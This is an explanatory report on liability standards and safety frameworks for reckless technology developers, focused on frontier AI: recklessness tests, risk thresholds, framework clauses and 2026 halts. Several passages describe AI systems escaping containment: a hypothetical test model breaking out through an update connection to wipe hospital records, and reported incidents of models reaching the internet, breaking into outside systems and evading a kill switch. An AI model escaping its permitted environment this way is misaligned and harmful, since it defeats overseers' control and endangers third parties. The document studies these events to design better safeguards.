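# Reckless Technology Developers: Rules to Protect Third Parties and How to Enforce Them

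## When a developer's risk falls on other people

Some technologies can injure people who never chose to be involved with them. A driverless car, for example, can injure a pedestrian at a crossing as well as the passenger who decided to ride in it. Rules against reckless technology developers exist mostly to protect people like the pedestrian. These rules come from criminal law, tort law (civil claims for injury and damage), regulations for particular industries and, in artificial intelligence (AI), policies that companies write for themselves.

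A *developer* is an organisation or person that builds a technology and controls its testing and release. A *third party* is someone exposed to the developer's risk who is neither its customer nor its partner and has not agreed to the risk. The risks that matter most come from *transformative* technologies, which are powerful enough to change how whole societies live, including people who never use them. Examples include AI, gene editing and climate intervention. Gene editing is the deliberate alteration of DNA. When a scientist edits an embryo, the person who will live with the result, and may pass it on, had no say. Climate intervention is a deliberate attempt to change the climate. In ocean fertilisation, for example, a ship spreads iron so that plankton will grow and take up carbon dioxide. People who fish those waters bear the risk whether or not anyone consulted them.

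An AI system can endanger other people before there is a product to sell. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe two ways this could happen: the system could escape its developer's control, or thieves could steal it and use it to speed up work on weapons. They also warn that companies may use their strongest systems in-house for long periods, where regulators can't see them. Using or testing a system inside the company, before or without public release, is usually called *internal deployment*.

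Many AI developers publish a *safety framework*, a policy that sets out which dangers the developer tests for, which safeguards it then needs, and when it will stop. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards may already carry legal weight in the United States, because courts there judge carelessness by what was reasonable, and a standard is some evidence of what was reasonable.

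### From bad luck to intent

Suppose a laboratory has built an AI system that is good at breaking into computers. Staff test it on a machine that should have no route to the internet, but a program that fetches software updates still has a connection. During a test the system gets out through that connection and wipes the records of a hospital in another city, and a patient there receives the wrong drug. Whether the laboratory has to pay compensation, and whether anyone in it has committed a crime, depends on which standard the law applies and, for most standards, on what people in the laboratory knew.

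Under *strict liability*, the laboratory must pay for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was or how good its isolation was. American law treats blasting with explosives roughly this way, and some scholars would extend the approach to advanced AI. Criminal law restricts punishment without fault more tightly. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for US states written by the American Law Institute (a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars), allows such punishment only for minor offences and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

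*Negligence* is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk. The laboratory would be negligent if nobody there checked the update program and a competent team would have. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, lists the main factors to weigh as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions (quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*).

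In a hypothetical example, each test carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape that would do $500 million of damage, so the expected damage is $500,000 a test. If closing the connection costs $20,000 of an engineer's time, a reasonable laboratory closes it. Arguing that every other laboratory leaves such connections open does not help much. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. This was common practice at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo lost without one.

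*Recklessness* is knowing of a serious and unjustified risk to others and going ahead anyway. Suppose the isolation has the same hole as before, but this time an engineer has written to the manager that the update program is still online and that the system could get out through it. The manager reads the message and still runs the test, because the release date is Friday.

The manager acts with *intent* if they want the system to attack the hospital or know that it almost certainly will. The *Model Penal Code* calls the first acting "purposely" and the second acting "knowingly", and it defines knowing about a result as being aware that it is practically certain. Tort law tends to treat both as intent. Few developers want to hurt strangers, so most of the argument is about the two middle standards.

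Whether a developer was reckless or merely negligent can affect both criminal liability and civil damages. When a criminal statute does not say what state of mind it requires, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness, so legislators who also want to reach careless developers have to specify in the statute that negligence is enough. In *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, Rapp (2008) explains that courts generally refuse punitive damages (money awarded beyond the victim's loss, to punish and deter) for mere negligence but may award them for recklessness.

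### Three tests of recklessness

Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" acts recklessly if doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The Code defines negligence in almost the same way and also requires a gross deviation, but the negligent person *should* have been aware of the risk and was not. Criminal negligence under the Code therefore requires a worse lapse than ordinary civil negligence.

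The word "unjustifiable" matters to developers because they can nearly always point to a good purpose. Hawaii copied the phrase, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* repeats the explanation given by the Code's reporter that someone can knowingly create even a substantial risk without being reckless if the purpose is proper, as a surgeon does. The comparison is too favorable to the laboratory, because a surgeon's patient normally agrees to the operation and stands to gain from it. The hospital patient in the example neither agreed to the risk nor stood to gain from it.

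The 2005 draft of Section 2 of the Restatement (Third), which Rapp quotes in full, sets two conditions for recklessness. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same position. The precaution must also be so slight a burden, relative to the size of the risk, that failing to take it shows indifference. In the example, a $20,000 precaution against a $500,000 risk might or might not meet the second condition. If the precaution were only pulling out a cable, it would be hard to argue that failing to take it did not show indifference.

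This test suits unlikely disasters better than the Code's does. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is "substantial", whereas under the Restatement they would compare the risk with the burden of removing it. Rapp objects that a person who creates a small risk and skips a precaution that would have been very little burden could count as reckless without having done anything most people would call immoral, and he expected many courts to balk at that. The objection has force for everyday risks, but much less for a small chance of mass casualties, where only the probability is small.

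English law changed its test for recklessness in *R v G* (2003), a case about two boys aged 11 and 12 who set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them burning under a bin. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. A jury convicted the boys under the older *Caldwell* test, by which a person could be reckless for giving no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to an ordinary prudent adult. All sides accepted that neither boy had appreciated the risk of the fire spreading as it did, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected the *Caldwell* test. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Criminal Damage*, now says that a person is reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances they know of.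 The risk need not be "substantial".

The three tests come apart when the manager's knowledge is less than complete.

| The manager | Model Penal Code | Restatement (Third) | *R v G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| saw the danger and ran the test anyway | Reckless, if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable and the lapse gross | Reckless, if the fix was cheap enough | Reckless, if running the test was unreasonable |
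| knew the connection was open but never thought about what could follow | Not reckless; negligent if the lapse was gross | Reckless, if the danger was obvious and the fix cheap enough | Not reckless |
| considered the danger and honestly concluded there was none | Not reckless; negligent if the mistake was gross | Possibly reckless, on the same terms | Not reckless |

The middle row is the troubling one because it rewards a manager for not thinking. Lord Diplock, who wrote the leading speech in *Caldwell*, thought that failing to consider a risk was no less blameworthy than seeing it and carrying on. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the Lords in *R v G* answered that it is wrong and unfair to convict people who saw no danger merely because someone else would have seen it, especially when they are children. In *Carry on Caldwell*, a note on an earlier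 stage of the case, Seneviratne records that the moral objection critics considered most damning was that people could be convicted under the old test even if they were unable to foresee the risk. One defendant was a 14-year-old of below-average intelligence.

That objection, though strong for children, is weak for a company with a security team. A laboratory that did not foresee an escape usually could have foreseen it if it had looked. Someone drafting a rule for developers therefore has good reason to add "or should have known", whatever standard the general criminal law applies to boys who start fires.

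*Opaque Recklessness* (Ferzan, 2001) describes people who know that their conduct is risky but fail to think through the specific harms. An example would be a manager who thinks "this test is a bit dodgy" but never considers how it could affect hospitals. Ferzan argues that to hold such people criminally responsible, the law must either widen its definition of recklessness or create a new category. Rapp goes further and doubts that decisions divide neatly into conscious and unconscious ones. Reviewing the American cases, Rapp found that courts were applying something close to moral intuition and calling it recklessness. If a statute forbids "reckless" development but leaves judges to define the word, the same confusion will probably follow.

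Even a clear test of recklessness helps only if the conduct falls within the offence. The test in *R v G* is an interpretation of the Criminal Damage Act 1971, and the Crown Prosecution Service notes that changing a computer's contents is not criminal damage under that Act unless it impairs the machine's physical condition. Wiping the hospital records would therefore fall outside the Act, however reckless the manager was, and prosecutors would have to use computer misuse law instead.

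### Why a developer's own caution falls short

A developer does not want a disaster either, because its staff have consciences and its customers would hear about it. But its own losses would usually be much smaller than the total losses across everyone affected.

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a decision an *external cost*. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion can earn an extra $300 million by running a dangerous test early, with a 1 in 200 chance of doing $100 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $500 million, which is more than the test would earn, but with no liability the developer gains $300 million. Even if a court were certain to hold it liable for all the damage, the developer could lose only the $10 billion it has. A 1 in 200 chance of that loss is an expected loss of $50 million, so running the test early is still worth $250 million to the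 developer.

Kierans and colleagues describe both nuclear energy and advanced AI as capable of causing more harm than any industry could compensate for. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiological damage from a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but the same paper notes that it does not limit the harm itself.

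Developers can reply that their work also benefits other people. A company that finds a cure captures only part of its value, so if the company must pay for all the harm it causes others but isn't rewarded for the benefits to them, it will do too little research. This is a fair reason to subsidise research but a poor one to leave the connection open, because closing it would delay the cure by a few days without making it less likely.

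A few days can matter to a company with rivals, though. Suppose two laboratories could each spend three months improving their isolation. If both do it, neither loses ground, but if only one does, the other reaches the market first and takes its customers. Each may then skip the work whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would prefer that both did it. Kierans and colleagues conclude from earlier research that competition pushes AI companies to race ahead at the expense of thorough safety practices. A rule that binds both laboratories removes the disadvantage of delaying, but urging one of them to be more careful does not.

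### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who weren't driven by greed or rivalry could still take unsafe steps. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several parties can each take some step on their own. All of them want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of whether the step is safe differ. The step goes ahead if even one party thinks it should, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is also the one most likely to be too optimistic. Auctions have a similar flaw, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

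Suppose ten developers are considering a dangerous step, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one takes the step is about 40%. With twenty developers, it is about 64%. To reduce the figure for ten developers to 5%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%.

Real developers' errors are correlated, because developers hire from the same universities and use many of the same tests. If all ten trust the same faulty test, they will tend to make mistakes at the same time. This correlation lowers the 40% towards 5%, but in the bad case all ten go ahead at once.

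The developer that takes the step may not be reckless or even negligent. Like the manager in the table's last row, it may have thought hard about the danger and still misjudged it. Punishment afterwards does little to prevent such mistakes, so the remedies have to work before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parties first share their evidence and reasoning. Failing that, they suggest that a party about to act alone should either ask why the others have held back and lower its own estimate accordingly, or defer to a group decision even when it disagrees.

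Giving every developer a veto would block too many safe steps. If each of the ten independently had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe step, about 40% of safe steps would be blocked. A majority vote would work far better in theory. With the same 5% error rate, the chance that six or more developers wrongly approve a dangerous step is about three in a million. Shared blind spots would make that chance much higher, and rivals with money at stake may not vote on safety alone.

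## What a safety framework should forbid and require

A safety framework records decisions, made in calm conditions, about what the developer will do if a test goes badly just before a release. Making those decisions well requires a view on how much risk a developer may impose on people who never agreed to it. The limit cannot be zero, because nobody could live by that rule.

### Risk without consent

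*The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (Hayenhjelm and Wolff, 2012) surveys the philosophical literature on the question and starts from the "problem of paralysis". Almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk, so a right never to face risk from others would rule out driving to work or lighting a stove in a block of flats. Allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms would avoid this problem, but it takes no account of who benefits and who is harmed. Under that rule, a laboratory could wipe a hospital's records every year as long as the laboratory's customers gained enough.

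Consent addresses part of the problem. A patient who agrees to surgery has weighed the danger against their own hopes, which nobody else can do as well. But a developer can't ask everyone its system might harm, and if it could, a single refusal would again stop development. In practice, a body that answers to the people exposed, such as a legislature or regulator, can decide instead. This is weaker than personal consent, but it stops the developer from deciding for everyone. Either kind of consent is meaningful only if people have been told about the risk.

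Shared benefit can justify some risks that nobody has agreed to. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic is the standard example, because drivers endanger one another but each benefits from being allowed to drive.

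AI developers can make a similar argument, since the hospital patient may one day take a drug that AI helped to find. But the patient gains nothing from the laboratory leaving its connection open until Friday. The exchange is also one-sided. Drivers endanger each other about equally, whereas the patient cannot endanger the laboratory and has no share in its profits.

Compensation makes the developer count the harm as its own cost and repairs some of the loss. But as Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a promise to pay victims afterwards does not remove the fear people feel beforehand. Compensation also cannot help people who have been killed, and no developer could pay for the largest disasters.

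Hayenhjelm and Wolff also discuss contractualism, a family of theories that ask whether each affected person could reasonably accept a rule. They conclude that nobody has yet worked out how to apply it to new risks that fall on huge numbers of people, such as climate change. Advanced AI poses the same kind of risk. But some prohibitions seem justified under any of these views. A framework should forbid a serious risk to outsiders that the developer could remove cheaply, because the outsiders get nothing in return for bearing it. It should also forbid risks too large for anyone to compensate, unless a public body has knowingly accepted them, and it needs to set a figure for "too large".

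### Numerical limits

Nuclear regulators have published such figures for decades. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a safety goal that reactor accidents should raise a neighbour's risk of accidental death by no more than 0.1%, or about 1 in 2 million a year. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992) treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

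Aviation regulators require any system failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", meaning about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance explains where the figure came from. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours, came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the one-in-10-million rate among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

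AI rules could divide risk the same way. If a government capped the yearly chance of some catastrophe from all AI developers combined at 1 in 10,000, and there were ten developers and five ways of causing it, the risk split equally would allow each developer a 1 in 500,000 chance for each way. A developer that sets its own limit without looking at the total could easily use the whole allowance.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. That is an expected 100 deaths a year, fewer than many ordinary products, such as ladders, cause.

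No year would look like the average, though, because in 9,999 years out of 10,000 the AI system would kill nobody. Engineers can learn from the accidents caused by a product that kills about 100 people every year, and courts can order payment for them, but the AI system would cause no accidents before the disaster. If five developers each ran such a system for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 0.5%, assuming their risks were independent.

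The verdict also depends on which limit is used. A hundred expected deaths a year among 8 billion people is a risk of 1 in 80 million per person, well within Britain's "broadly acceptable" range. But the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposed a separate guideline for large accidents, which treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If that limit falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, it becomes 1 in 100 million a year for an accident that kills a million people. The AI system exceeds this by a factor of 10,000. A framework that limits only the risk to each individual would therefore permit the risks of mass death it is meant to prevent.

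Engineers can defend a figure like one in a billion because they know how often valves and sensors fail. Nobody has comparable records of AI systems helping people build weapons. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses this difficulty and compares two kinds of threshold. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and size of harm. For example, a company might say that its system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals doing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability beyond which the company considers the system too dangerous without further safeguards. The paper finds risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends setting the risk threshold first, using it to help choose the capability threshold, and relying mainly on the capability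 threshold for decisions.

A made-up example shows how a risk limit connects to a capability threshold. Suppose the limit is an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts guess that 20 people with basic training would seriously try in a given year, and that a system able to guide them through every step would give each a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The added risk is about 2%, or 200 times the limit. That ability then becomes the capability threshold, and safeguards have to cut the risk by a factor of 200. If only 2 people would try, a factor of 20 is enough. Such guesses are poor grounds for a release decision, but writing them down lets outsiders see and challenge the company's assumptions.

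### The clauses

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already contained the basic design, in which a developer sets thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each, and is ready to pause if the safeguards are missing. The details differ greatly between companies' frameworks.

Anthropic's framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as its latest version on December 2, 2026. OpenAI's rules are spread across documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets thresholds, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now handles a model from training to release. This report uses the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, which may have been revised since.

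A safety framework should cover internal deployment as well as public release. A framework that began at release would miss the laboratory whose system escaped during a test. It would also miss the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, when models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the fullest outside account of OpenAI's rules and the incident, reports that the models reached the internet through a service for fetching software packages, and that the one that did most of the damage was a research model OpenAI never planned to release.

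OpenAI now reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to staff use, and again before releasing it to the public. Once staff are using it, a model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI describes as a major change in the danger. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with American and European law, covers internal deployment only in some cases.

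Anthropic promises that if it finds an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, whether from misalignment (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or from automating research, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. Staff could therefore use the model for weeks before outsiders learned of the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review before internal deployment, so its practice may be stricter than its written minimum.

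The **trigger** is the finding that brings further duties into force. Anthropic has four triggers. Two cover different levels of help with chemical or biological weapons, one covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers the automation of research. The last applies, among other cases, if AI progress runs at double its normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic revised that definition in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

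xAI's 2025 text uses numbers that anyone can check, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information. But a refusal rate is a poor guide to danger. If a system wrongly answers 4% of such requests, and each rewording is an independent try, someone who asks 25 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. Meta's trigger for its top category is whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its listed catastrophes. Read literally, a model stops being unique once a rival's model can do the same thing.

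Tests can miss abilities that a system has, which is why *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes full effort in testing. A sensible trigger would therefore apply when the developer *cannot rule out* the dangerous ability, so that weak evidence leads to more caution. It should also cover events that a capability threshold would not catch, such as a fairly ordinary model getting through a badly configured connection.

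Anthropic puts its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns of one table. For example, once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access could not use the models to cause catastrophe. Its own column lists work it will do, such as logging all critical development activities and analysing the logs with AI. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI that advanced. OpenAI promises a result, that its safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but does not say how much remaining risk is acceptable.

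A drafter can do better by naming the attack that a safeguard must withstand and who will attempt it. Cost is a fair objection to stricter requirements. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. That is expensive but hardly prohibitive for a system that might break into other companies.

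**The halt condition.** METR lists commitments to halt development among the elements common to these policies, but the largest change of 2026 weakened one such commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces the promise to pause to the policy's first version. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has committed to delay in only two situations, both defined by what its competitors are doing, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in others.

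OpenAI bars the release of a model with High capability until it has reduced the risk enough. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Meta's 2025 framework calls for development to stop at its Critical level. Google DeepMind requires an internal body to accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before release.

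**Notice to affected outsiders** is the weakest clause in every framework. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI investigates every safeguard failure, harmful or not, and discloses it when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. This process began in September 2026, when the company disclosed six cases at once (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated dangers.

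These methods all inform the public or the authorities, but they may not reach the hospital whose records are disappearing. A framework should name who contacts affected outsiders and set a deadline in hours, because the hospital can still switch to paper if it is warned promptly.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and the plans that depend on it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk* (the risk a product adds to the existing risk, including that from rivals' products), the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can ask for a review in other cases. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether the company followed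 its own procedures.

OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice of an internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial, begun by OpenAI in November 2026, that places four outside organisations inside the company to examine its models and safeguards. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, a step recommended for the whole industry in a White House accord. At both companies, executives who are also responsible for revenue normally make the final decision, and neither company's written framework gives an outsider the power to stop a run.

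| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025 text) | Meta (2025 text) | xAI (2025 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Publishes an analysis of riskier internal models within 30 days | Reviews models before staff use and before release | Reviews large internal uses of systems that could speed up AI research | Restricts access to models rated High or Critical | Sets its numerical limits for deployment |
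| Trigger | Four capability thresholds | High and Critical capability | "Critical capability levels" | Help towards a listed catastrophe | Rates of harmful answers and dishonesty |
| Safeguards owed | Keeps present protections and plans stronger ones | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" risk | Security measures and a safety case | Enough to bring risk down to moderate | Refusals and filters |
| Halt condition | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals | No release at High, and no development at Critical, without safeguards | No release until an internal body accepts the safety case | Stop development at Critical | Possible shutdown in an emergency |
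| Notice to outsiders | Regular public reports | Disclosure where possible and appropriate | Aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risk | No duty to warn people exposed | Possible alert to police about an imminent threat |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with board and trust | Company leaders, on advice from a safety group | Internal governance bodies | Senior managers | Staff assigned to each risk |
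| Who checks | Outside reviewers in some cases, plus a yearly procedural review | Board committee, plus four outside assessors on trial | Mainly internal bodies | Mainly internal staff | Mainly internal staff |

### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two more checked the scores for consistency. The team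 published its reasons for each of the 780 scores.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
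| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copies the best existing commitment on every point. It would score three times the median, so companies cannot easily claim that better frameworks are impossible to write. The gap is widest in governance, even though older industries have long had working models. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

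No company scored 25% or more on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms, so AI has almost no counterpart to the numerical limits above. No company described a process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed.

A low score is weaker evidence about a company's behaviour than it looks, because the researchers graded what companies had written down. A careful company would score badly if its document was terse, and good drafting would earn a careless company a high score. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limits) despite a written commitment to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattack ability, and the final version,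 published the following month, omitted them.

SaferAI, which conducted the study, had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with a score of 24%. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning, so anyone can recheck the scores.

The averaging is a bigger problem for someone drafting rules, because a company can offset a weak halt condition with a high score for its reporting lines, which cannot stop a dangerous run by themselves. Anthropic's leading score is also out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of its policy, which promised not to proceed without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. The new policy adds external reviews but drops the unconditional promise, and it is hard to guess how the same method would score it.

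### Halts in practice

OpenAI gave halt clauses their best test in 2026 when it stopped work twice and withheld a model. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI mainly cited the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical ability in cyberattacks.

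The Preparedness Framework probably required part of this, because its duties at the Critical threshold begin before release. But on August 7 OpenAI had determined only that Astra may be Critical, and the 2025 text is unclear about whether that is enough to trigger those duties. OpenAI chose the cautious reading. It let some Astra training continue where the new security controls were in place and kept the rest paused, which fits a rule that requires safeguards during development.

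The Hugging Face incident is harder to connect to any threshold. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. An escape prompted the pause, but the framework's triggers concerned abilities. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023.

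The second halt ran from September 20 to October 1. An AI agent in training, working on a search task, found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, the training job stopped about two and a half hours after that. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reported that the model's kill switch had failed.

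In August OpenAI had written that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. By that standard the job ran roughly two hours too long. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models for eleven days, found the cause and blocked the route at two independent layers. This was much more than its rules required, since the written procedure called only for a pause in the suspicious activity and no capability threshold called for a general halt over one stray question to a chatbot.

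OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever the researcher's program does. The output also stops if the control breaks down. A halt clause should include this sort of detail, because a promise to stop protects people little if stopping takes hours.

The withheld model was GPT-6.1 Astra. The Preparedness Framework bars the release of a High-capability model until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risk, but it lets OpenAI's leaders decide when that has happened. They could probably have added some extra monitoring, written a memo expressing confidence that the risk was low enough, and released the model without clearly breaking a written rule.

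On September 28, during the second halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

Anthropic's restraint has been voluntary too. In August it said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, Axios reported. By November 30 it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's recent steps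 as voluntary and unilateral. He also rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

Developers can fairly cite these episodes as an argument for discretion. OpenAI's managers stopped work over a problem that the 2025 framework did not cover, and a rigid list of triggers would have let them continue. But they could also have chosen not to stop, and an outsider reading the framework in June could not have predicted their decision. A mandatory minimum keeps the advantage of discretion, because a developer can always stop sooner than the rule requires.

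A clause based on the experience of 2026 might require the developer to stop the affected runs if it lacks the safeguards for a listed ability that it cannot rule out, or if a system reaches anything outside its permitted environment. The developer would have to stop them within a fixed number of minutes, using a control that the team running the job cannot override. Work would resume only after someone with no stake in the release date had accepted a written account of the cause and the repair. This clause would have covered Astra in August and the escape in September. Withholding a finished model such as GPT-6.1 Astra requires a separate rule that the developer publish a pass mark for safety tests before it knows the model's score.

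## What to do when a rival developer is reckless

A developer that stops work while its rivals carry on usually loses ground to them, and such restraint is harder to keep up when a rival is openly careless. OpenAI's leaders wrote that their September halt came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

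Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example has closed its connection and added filters that stop its system from helping strangers break into hospitals. A rival then releases an equally capable system with filters that anyone can switch off. The laboratory could weaken its own filters to match or keep them. It could also warn the authorities and the public, refuse to sell the rival its tools, or offer to help fix the problem.

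Offering help is a sensible first step because it takes little effort and the rival may be mistaken rather than reckless, as in the unilateralist's curse, where the developer that most underestimates a risk is the one most likely to go ahead. The rival might reconsider after seeing someone else's test results. Competitors can evaluate each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have already done.

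If the rival ignores the offer, the laboratory should warn the authorities before telling the public how the filters fail, since the details would also help attackers. Officials may suspect a competitor's motives, so the warning should include tests they can repeat. Refusing to do business with the rival pressures it only if it cannot buy the same tools elsewhere.

Weakening the filters is the tempting choice, and several safety frameworks leave room for it.

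### Competitor clauses

A *competitor clause* is a passage in a safety framework that lets a developer change its safeguards when a rival releases something dangerous without comparable safeguards. OpenAI adopted one in April 2025, and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for using it. The company must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the company has met these conditions.

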